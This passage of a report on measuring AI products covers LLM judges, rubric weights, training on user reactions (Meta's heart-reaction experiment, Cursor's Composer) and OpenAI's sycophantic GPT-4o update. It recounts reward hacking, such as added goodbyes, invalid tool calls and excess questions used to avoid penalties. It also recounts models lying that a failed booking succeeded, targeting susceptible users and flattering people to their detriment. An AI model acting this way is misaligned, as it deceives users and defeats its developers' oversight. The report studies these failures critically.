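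The rubric had seven qualities, each scored from 1 to 5. Empathy had a weight of 20%, for example, and consistency with the brand 5%. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, received a conversation and the rubric, and had to write out its reasoning before giving each score. The rubric included controls against known biases of AI judges, such as a preference for long or fluent answers and for text like their own. If a customer had raised no objections, the judge could mark "handling objections" as not applicable, and the other qualities then counted for more. Software combined the scores into a weighted total for each conversation. A dashboard would normally show the average of those totals.

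Each of these choices affects the number. The sample of 60 suits a study of what distinguishes successful conversations, but its average is a poor guide to a typical conversation, because 42% of the sample ended in a sale, compared with about 0.5% of all conversations. The judge may also misgrade a conversation, or grade it correctly on qualities that don't matter.

### How a worse version can score higher

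The effect of misgrading is easiest to see with a judge that only passes or fails each answer. Let *p* be the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that are actually good. Let *s* be the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *f* the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake. The dashboard then shows

observed pass rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

The first term counts the good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts the bad answers that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose a bank is replacing its assistant with a new version that makes more mistakes but writes more fluently, which makes the mistakes harder for the judge to spot.

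| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate *p* | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Good answers passed *s* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad answers passed *f* | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.76 | 0.80 |

For the old version, good answers contribute 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 to the score and bad ones contribute 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, for a total of 0.76. For the new version, good answers contribute 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 and bad ones contribute 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, for a total of 0.80. The dashboard score therefore rises by 4 points even though the share of good answers has fallen by 5 points, from 80% to 75%.

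If *f* had stayed at 0.20, the new version would have scored 0.725, and the team would have seen the decline. Any *f* above 0.34 makes the new version look better, so a smaller rise than the one to 0.50 would also have hidden the decline. A team that keeps whichever changes raise the judge's score will also tend to accumulate changes that raise *f*, because those changes raise the score just as real improvements do.

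A team that knows *s* and *f* can correct the score by solving the formula for *p*:

*p* = (observed pass rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Using each version's own error rates, this correction gives the true values of (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.80 for the old version and (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.75 for the new one. But a team estimates error rates by comparing the judge with human labels, which it has usually collected on the old version. If the team applies the old *f* of 0.20 to the new version, it gets (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 0.86. The corrected gain is then nearly 6 points, which is further from the true 5-point drop than the uncorrected gain of 4 points.

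The team therefore needs many new labels for the new version. Suppose an expert labels 200 of its answers, chosen at random. About 50 will be bad, so the estimate of *f* has a margin of error of about ±14 points. The same labels also give the true pass rate directly, to within about ±6 points, without the judge. Adding the judge's grades for any number of further answers would narrow that margin only to about ±5.4, because a judge that passes half of all bad answers provides little information. With the old version's *f* of 0.20, the judge's grades would help more, narrowing the margin from about ±5.5 to ±4.2.

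Knowing how often the judge agrees with an expert is also not enough. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but never catches a bad answer. Reporting *s* and *f* separately would reveal the problem.

### Grading the wrong qualities

Better grading doesn't help if the rubric gives points for qualities that have little to do with the outcome, as Chen and colleagues' rubric partly did. The table shows how each quality correlated with a sale, and its weight before and after they revised the rubric.

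| Quality | Original weight | Correlation with a sale | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.368 | 10% |
| Pacing (when to press on or pause) | 20% | 0.354 | 40% |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 | 10% |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 | 15% |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 | 15% |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 | 10% |
| Memory for earlier details | 10% | 0.018 | 0% |

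The revised weights are the ones that raised the total score's correlation with sales from 0.272 to 0.351. (The paper calls the 0.272 total equally weighted, but it used the weights in the table. Truly equal weights gave 0.230.)

With 60 conversations, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Only the first two in the table remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven qualities at once. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gap between the best single quality and the total could be due to chance. The 0.351 is probably an overestimate, since it was the highest result from six sets of weights that they compared on the same conversations. When they chose weights on 45 conversations and tested them on the other 15, the average correlation was 0.294, compared with 0.179 for equal weights, but results varied widely across these small tests.

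The revision also halves the weight given to finding out the customer's needs, which had the highest correlation. This is probably because the weights came from a pilot study of 14 conversations, in which pacing looked far more important than anything else.

That pilot was misleading in a more serious way, and a team that trusted it might have thrown out a rubric that was only mediocre. Conversations that ended without a sale scored higher on average than those that ended with one, 2.70 against 2.48 out of 5. But an AI sales agent handled ten of the 14 conversations, and humans made all three sales. The human conversations were also drawn from completed sales, and the AI ones from chats with high engagement. The AI agent scored well on memory but made no sales, which was enough to reverse the pattern. In the later sample, which included only human agents, conversations that led to a sale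 scored higher, at 2.82 against 2.46.

Testing single replies can also miss failures that appear over a whole conversation. Chen and colleagues took 50 points in human agents' successful conversations and compared the human's reply with the one the AI would have given. Each side won 19 times, and 12 were ties. Over whole conversations, the AI did much worse. In six of the ten AI conversations from the pilot, it kept selling after the customer had refused at least three times.

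These results don't show that coaching agents to score higher on pacing would increase sales. Customers who already want to buy are easy to talk to, which may make an agent's pacing look better than it is. A sale also doesn't necessarily benefit the customer. In a set of conversations that ended in a purchase, half showed problems with trust afterwards and 43% mentioned a refund. Some of the buyers were elderly parents who had paid on impulse late at night. Those conversations would score high on a rubric tuned to predict payment.

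### What the person who asked for it wanted

Many products have no recorded outcome like a sale. The closest substitute is the opinion of the person who asked for the work, and teams often ask an AI judge to predict it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for a research assistant they had built. The assistant infers a researcher's interests from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor a report to those interests, and writes the report.

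The team first tested its tailored suggestions offline, with invented users and an AI judge. The judge preferred them to generic suggestions more than 90% of the time. But in an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally. The offline comparison had shown that the tailored suggestions fitted the user's profile, but the team still didn't know whether users wanted that.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the assistant, and collected 1,044 judgements. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Their complaints about the rest fell into nine common types, and the offline measures had detected none of them. For example, some suggestions were so specific that they would have excluded useful material, and some reports were too vague to be informative.

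The researchers tested whether AI judges could find these faults when told what to look for. They gave four models a definition of each fault, six worked examples and the material the user had seen, and asked whether the user had been satisfied. None of the models did significantly better than always answering "satisfied", which would be right two-thirds of the time because the test contained two outputs that a user liked for every one that the same user disliked.

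The researchers acknowledge that a more elaborate prompt, or a reward model trained on many more examples, might do better. The sample is small and consists entirely of computer scientists. Satisfaction is also a proxy, because a pleasing report can still mislead its reader. Still, the judges had far more guidance than a typical rubric gives, and it didn't help them predict what these people would like.

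### One average for several tasks

Teams often try to improve an assistant by adding general advice to its prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. Commey (2026) tested this in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, using two small open models and three kinds of task: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions with citations to a source, and following formatting instructions. Simple programs graded the answers, so no AI judge could distort the results. The table shows how many cases one of the models, Qwen 2.5, passed.

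| Prompt | Data extraction (of 30) | Cited answers (of 30) | Instructions (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Basic plus generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Basic plus full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |

With the generic rules, the total hardly changed, even though the number of cited answers that passed fell from 26 to 9. The full system prompt is more likely to mislead a team that watches only the total, because it raised the overall pass rate from 56% to 72% while the number of properly cited answers fell by ten. If most of the product's users came for cited answers, the change would have made the product worse for them.

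A team also can't assume that a prompt will have the same effect on a different model. With the other model, Llama 3, the generic rules raised passes on cited answers from 19 to 22. Even a prompt that Commey wrote specifically to avoid conflicts with the tasks lowered both models' scores on cited answers.

The experiment was small. Each model answered each case once, and Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests. The check on cited answers searched for citation marks and expected words, so it couldn't show whether a source supported the answer. Larger models may be less sensitive to this kind of change. Commey concludes only that teams should test prompt changes on each task separately, and does not claim that generic prompts are bad.

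### Reading transcripts

Separate scores help only if the team has thought of the right categories, and the usual advice for finding them is to read records of what the product did. Husain describes how this worked at Nurture Boss, the company whose apartment assistant struggled with dates. The team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation beside a space for notes, and wrote down anything that looked wrong. A language model then sorted the notes into types of failure, and the team counted how many fell into each. Three types accounted for more than 60% of the problems: mishandling dates, losing track of the conversation, and failing to recognise when to hand over to a person. A team that started from a standard list of measures, such as toxicity or invented facts, could easily have missed all three.

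Once a team knows what tends to go wrong, Husain recommends that someone who knows the subject, such as a leasing agent or a lawyer, label each output as a pass or a fail and explain why. With numeric scores, experts spend a lot of effort deciding between a 3 and a 4, and the company still has to decide what is good enough. When Husain included the expert's explanations as examples in the AI judge's instructions, the judge's agreement with the expert was often 15% to 20% higher. These figures come from Husain's own consulting projects, without a comparison group, and Husain sells a course on the method. But a team can find out within a day or two whether the method reveals anything new.

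Reviewers who see only the transcript would still miss a failure like Dana's, so they need all the relevant context in one place, as Husain advises.

The expert's standards can also change during grading. Husain quotes a paper by Shankar and colleagues, *Who Validates the Validators?*, which found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. The specialist at Honeycomb who noticed inconsistencies in his own grading is an example. The change is often good, because the later criteria come from seeing real failures that nobody had imagined at the start.

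Changes in an expert's standards make scores from different months hard to compare. If an expert passed 80% of answers in January and 75% in April, the product may have got worse, or the expert may have become stricter. Judgments of the same work can differ widely. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that their own projects had once accepted, although some of those rejections may reflect disagreement between maintainers rather than a change in anyone's standards. A team can check for such a change by keeping a set of January's answers and mixing them, unlabelled, into April's batch. If the expert now passes only 75% of January's answers too, the product probably hasn't changed.

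## Training models on user reactions

Some companies train their models on user reactions because expert grades are slow and expensive to collect, while users react to a product all day for free. The company logs conversations along with any hearts, thumbs or other reactions, and trains a reward model to predict the reaction from the conversation. The product's model then answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The company deploys the updated model and uses people's reactions to it as data for the next round.

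The rounds of training have to continue because a reward model becomes outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on annotators' preferences up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in only 57% of October's comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Adding October's data to the training raised this to 72%.

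Training on a metric optimises for it much more strongly than choosing among 20 finished versions in a live test. The team running the test can only pick a version with the habits it already has, whereas training can make a rare habit common. Suppose a model includes an unprompted goodbye in 1% of its answers, and the reward model always scores those answers highest. In each round, the model generates four answers to every prompt and is trained to imitate the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the four contains a goodbye is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, so after one round about 4% of the model's answers include one. Three more rounds raise the rate to 15%, 47% and 92%. Real reward models favour such habits less strongly, and developers usually penalise a model for changing too much from its starting version, so real habits grow more slowly.

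### Meta's Love Reaction experiment

The goodbye example is only slightly exaggerated. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, to earn "Love Reactions", the hearts users can leave on a reply by pressing and holding it.

They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link, they compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active on days 8 to 14. After controlling for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, they found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

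This is a fairly weak reason to train on hearts. People who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and come back more often. Hearts also appear on only about 0.1% of messages, so no new model will raise their share by 10 points. The best version in the experiment raised the share by 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the regression also counted hearts per message, that gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from their live test.

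The researchers trained the love reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. It scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a helpfulness reward, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight on the love reward. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

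| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, this means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much too large to be luck. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can leave many hearts.

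Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret, since a reward model of this type converts them into the probability that an annotator would prefer one answer to another. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which corresponds to a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer, compared with 52% for the moderate version. The loss is therefore modest, at least as measured by the reward model, and the researchers thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance.

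The researchers generally found that love and helpfulness scores rose together, and they attribute the loss of helpfulness to a limited training budget, since training for hearts leaves less of it for helpfulness. Training for hearts conflicted more directly with safety, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even a correct one, so the love reward model gave refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

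### Where the goodbyes came from

The love-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation, and the high-scoring reply was to say it had been nice chatting and wish the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes.

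In the logs, people tended to leave a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The heart may well have been thanks for help given several messages earlier, but the reward model learned to score the farewell highly. Training then added farewells to conversations that users had not finished. This is a causal Goodhart failure, because saying goodbye is correlated with user satisfaction but does little to cause it.

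The goodbyes probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. If a reply with "bye" is about twice as likely to get a heart, then raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the number of hearts by only about 2%, compared with the actual gain of 28%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. A team that banned the word would remove the most embarrassing symptom and keep nearly all of the gain, without knowing whether the warmer answers helped users. Han and colleagues suggest a better remedy, rewarding a predicted heart only if the answer also scores high on helpfulness, but they left it for future work.

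Hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't always stop the trained model from using it more. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating the style of earlier messages in the logged conversations. When each version of a model is trained on conversations with earlier versions, stylistic patterns can carry over through the logs as well as through the reward.

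### A correlation of 0.95

Before training anything on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether the love reward model could predict live behaviour. For each of ten chatbot versions, they averaged the reward model's scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. A team could use such a score to catch a version that users will like less before releasing it.

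However, the developers had not directly trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. The correlation shows that the score can rank versions that differ for other reasons but, like an AI judge's accuracy figure, it can't show that the score will still work once a model has been trained to raise it.

The live test provides a little evidence on this. The love score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The sizes of these increases aren't strictly comparable, because hearts were far more common in the reward model's training data than in real traffic. But the score ranked the three versions in the same order as hearts did, so it still predicted hearts after this amount of training. Any over-optimisation peak of the kind Gao and colleagues measured would take more training to reach.

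One of Meta's AI character models seems to have been tuned too closely to its reward model. When Nie and colleagues compared version 12 with its predecessor on prompts from real users, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But in the live test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning sign. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of trouble, and engagement rose again in later versions.

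The 0.95 also doesn't show whether hearts reflect a benefit to the user. A customer like Dana might well leave a heart on the message that falsely promises her a provisional credit, and a reward model that predicted that heart would be accurate. Han and colleagues call hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction, but warn that the score used alone would mainly capture positive tone.

Nie and colleagues built reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that the models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team now uses the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers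 for training data, which still favours answers that draw these reactions, but less strongly than direct reinforcement learning would.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Developers can avoid a reward model's errors by training directly on user reactions. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) tested this in a recommender system and argues that it reduces the risk of reward hacking. Training on direct user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. This removes errors in predicting what users will do, but it does not show whether the extra watching is good for them.

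Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses signals closer to the purpose of its product. Its model, Composer, reads a developer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer on its users' behaviour. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from live sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version through its offline tests and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

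The speed ensures that nearly all the data come from the version in training, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response delays fell by 10.3%, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. The figures are Cursor's own, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, a developer who keeps an edit has usually found some use for it, so kept edits are a more informative signal than heart reactions.

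Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to call tools to do things such as read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. A failed attempt earned a penalty, which made similar attempts less likely, but a discarded example earned none. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

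The model also learned to avoid penalties by asking a question instead of editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor has not published its reward function, but as an illustration, suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if not, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores higher. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage the model from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

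Meta's chatbot asked too few questions and Cursor's asked too many, though neither company meant to change how often its model asked. The benefit of a good question comes a few messages later, so a reward based on one reply at a time can easily overvalue or undervalue it.

Counting broken tool calls as failures was only a partial fix. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, which describes a later model, explains that one bad call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward for a long task. The company therefore inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, sees how the model's choices change, and trains it to make the improved choice without the hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies a similar idea to chat, using the user's next message as the hint. If the user asks for a more direct answer, the model learns to leave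 out the filler. This reportedly improved results on standard tests without harming other abilities. A written complaint contains far more information than a missing heart reaction, but it still depends on the user knowing that something is wrong.

### Harms that users don't notice

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit than a simulation does, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and object when a trick gets in their way, and their objections help developers find the problem.

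Training on live sessions has some advantages over simulation. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and try tricks there to earn more reward. Live sessions remove the difference between training and real use. They also include requests that nobody would think to simulate.

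But as Jackson and colleagues state themselves, the argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". It didn't in their example of the clarifying questions, where users' behaviour already fed into the reward but the reward still favoured fewer edits. Staff corrected this because they were monitoring the editing rate. If nobody had tracked that number, the problem might have gone unnoticed for some time.

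Users can also penalise only what they notice before the company records the reward. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some of the problems caused by bad code take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the study found that they later slowed the projects down.

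These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before it had the Composer model, so the study doesn't measure how live training affects code. The comparison is also observational, and teams may have adopted Cursor just as they were planning a burst of work. The study does show that developers can accept code that makes their later work harder. Under a reward based on whether edits persist, such code would count as a success, at least until someone rewrote it.

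Evidence from chatbots bears more directly on Cursor's argument. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, examined more than 500,000 user-rated ones. Approval was above average for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs and for those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users therefore approved of some harmful conversations without recognising the harm.

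The pattern is partly a result of the method, because researchers often identified the regretted actions from users' complaints, and people who complain naturally give low ratings. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But if a company trained a model on these ratings, the most misleading conversations would tend to count as successes.

A carefully built reward model may reduce this problem. The same study tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model scored 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited undue influence over the user. Choosing the top-scoring answer had little effect on how common such influence was. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it would not have protected users.

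### When only a few users are susceptible

An average rating can also hide problems when a model behaves differently with different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, over several rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

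One of their settings closely resembles Dana's case. The assistant tries to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking.

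In another setting, users asked for personal advice, and some gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain those cues. Adding safety examples to the training data barely changed how the model treated susceptible users but improved its test scores, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

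The overall approval rate on a dashboard can hide a large change in how a model treats a few users. Suppose a new model raises the approval rate among the susceptible 2% of users from 60% to 90% by telling them what they want to hear, and nothing changes for anyone else. The overall rate rises by 0.6 points, which looks like a small improvement.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers wrote the simulated users' profiles to make the susceptible users recognisable, and real people may give fewer clues or react differently. The models are also old and weak by current standards, although a stronger model would presumably be better at detecting such clues.

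Events since then have supported the broader concern about user feedback, but not the specific finding about targeting. Within six months, OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update it had trained partly on thumbs data. Meta's experiment found reward hacking with real users, in the much milder form of unwanted goodbyes. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* confirm that real users sometimes reward answers that mislead them, but the study did not test whether training on ratings teaches a model to target those users. Han and colleagues' experiment can't show this either, because they split their results by type of conversation, not by how susceptible the user was.

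Companies are still interested in the method. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers who train on such feedback inspect suspicious conversations from the training process, because these contain the cues that a general-purpose test leaves out.

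## User ratings and return visits as measures of benefit

Companies also use people's reactions to decide which version of a product to release, and OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows how that can go wrong. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users' reactions also counted in its favour in the review it had to pass before release.

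### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline test scores generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

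The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI lists thumbs clicks among the measures it uses in such tests, and a model trained to please the people who click will score well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details missing from OpenAI's account. Engineers built many candidate versions, and the company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in the A/B test that followed, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off and was too eager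 to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. The daily return figures also come only from employees. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures but doesn't give the results.

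OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. But the reporters say the version it restored, a March update called GG, was also too sycophantic, citing a post by the chief executive, Sam Altman, about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

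OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative evidence if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It did not say how serious a problem would have to be, or promise to announce the launches it blocked. To outsiders, a blocked update would look like any other delay, so they cannot easily check how the rule works in practice.

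One correct warning doesn't show that testers should have a veto. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. If testers say that most updates feel slightly off, the comment carries little information. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had objected to updates that turned out well. A company could measure this by recording each objection before launch and checking it against later complaints.

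Lambert also rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people using it. He calls the episode a training and evaluation error, and says the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs don't think about user retention at all. His account is compatible with what the employees told the Times, because the company could have built many versions and then chosen one that brought people back, even if nobody who trained HH was aiming for return visits.

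### Advice that people rate highly

The update's popularity in the A/B test doesn't show how flattering answers affect the people who like them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both how people rated such answers and how the answers affected those same people.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight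 rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how the average ratings of people who got the sycophantic version differed from those of people who got the other one.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
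| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The 28% fall is 1.45 points on a seven-point scale, and the 10% fall is 0.49 points. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice. A company that compared the two chatbots on quality, trust or intention to return would have chosen the sycophantic one.

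Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, about as often as people who used the other version described theirs that way. A third experiment, with 801 people, told some that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. A cooler, more machine-like style didn't reduce the effect either. A team that responded to complaints about flattery by removing exclamation marks would probably not fix this problem.

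The experiments compare only approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from being told off. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The study also recorded what people intended to do straight after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

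### Three weeks of agreement

A later project with some of the same researchers added the missing comparison. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The researchers used GPT-4o in all five and made a neutral version by using a second model call to remove validating language from its answers.

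Flattery looks less harmful in the short term when compared with a neutral chatbot. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures. But it suggests that some of the difference they found may have come from the chatbot that criticised people.

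The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked topics where uncritical approval could do harm, so the results may not apply to ordinary requests for advice.

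After each session, people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, the sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so if satisfaction follows a normal distribution, the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

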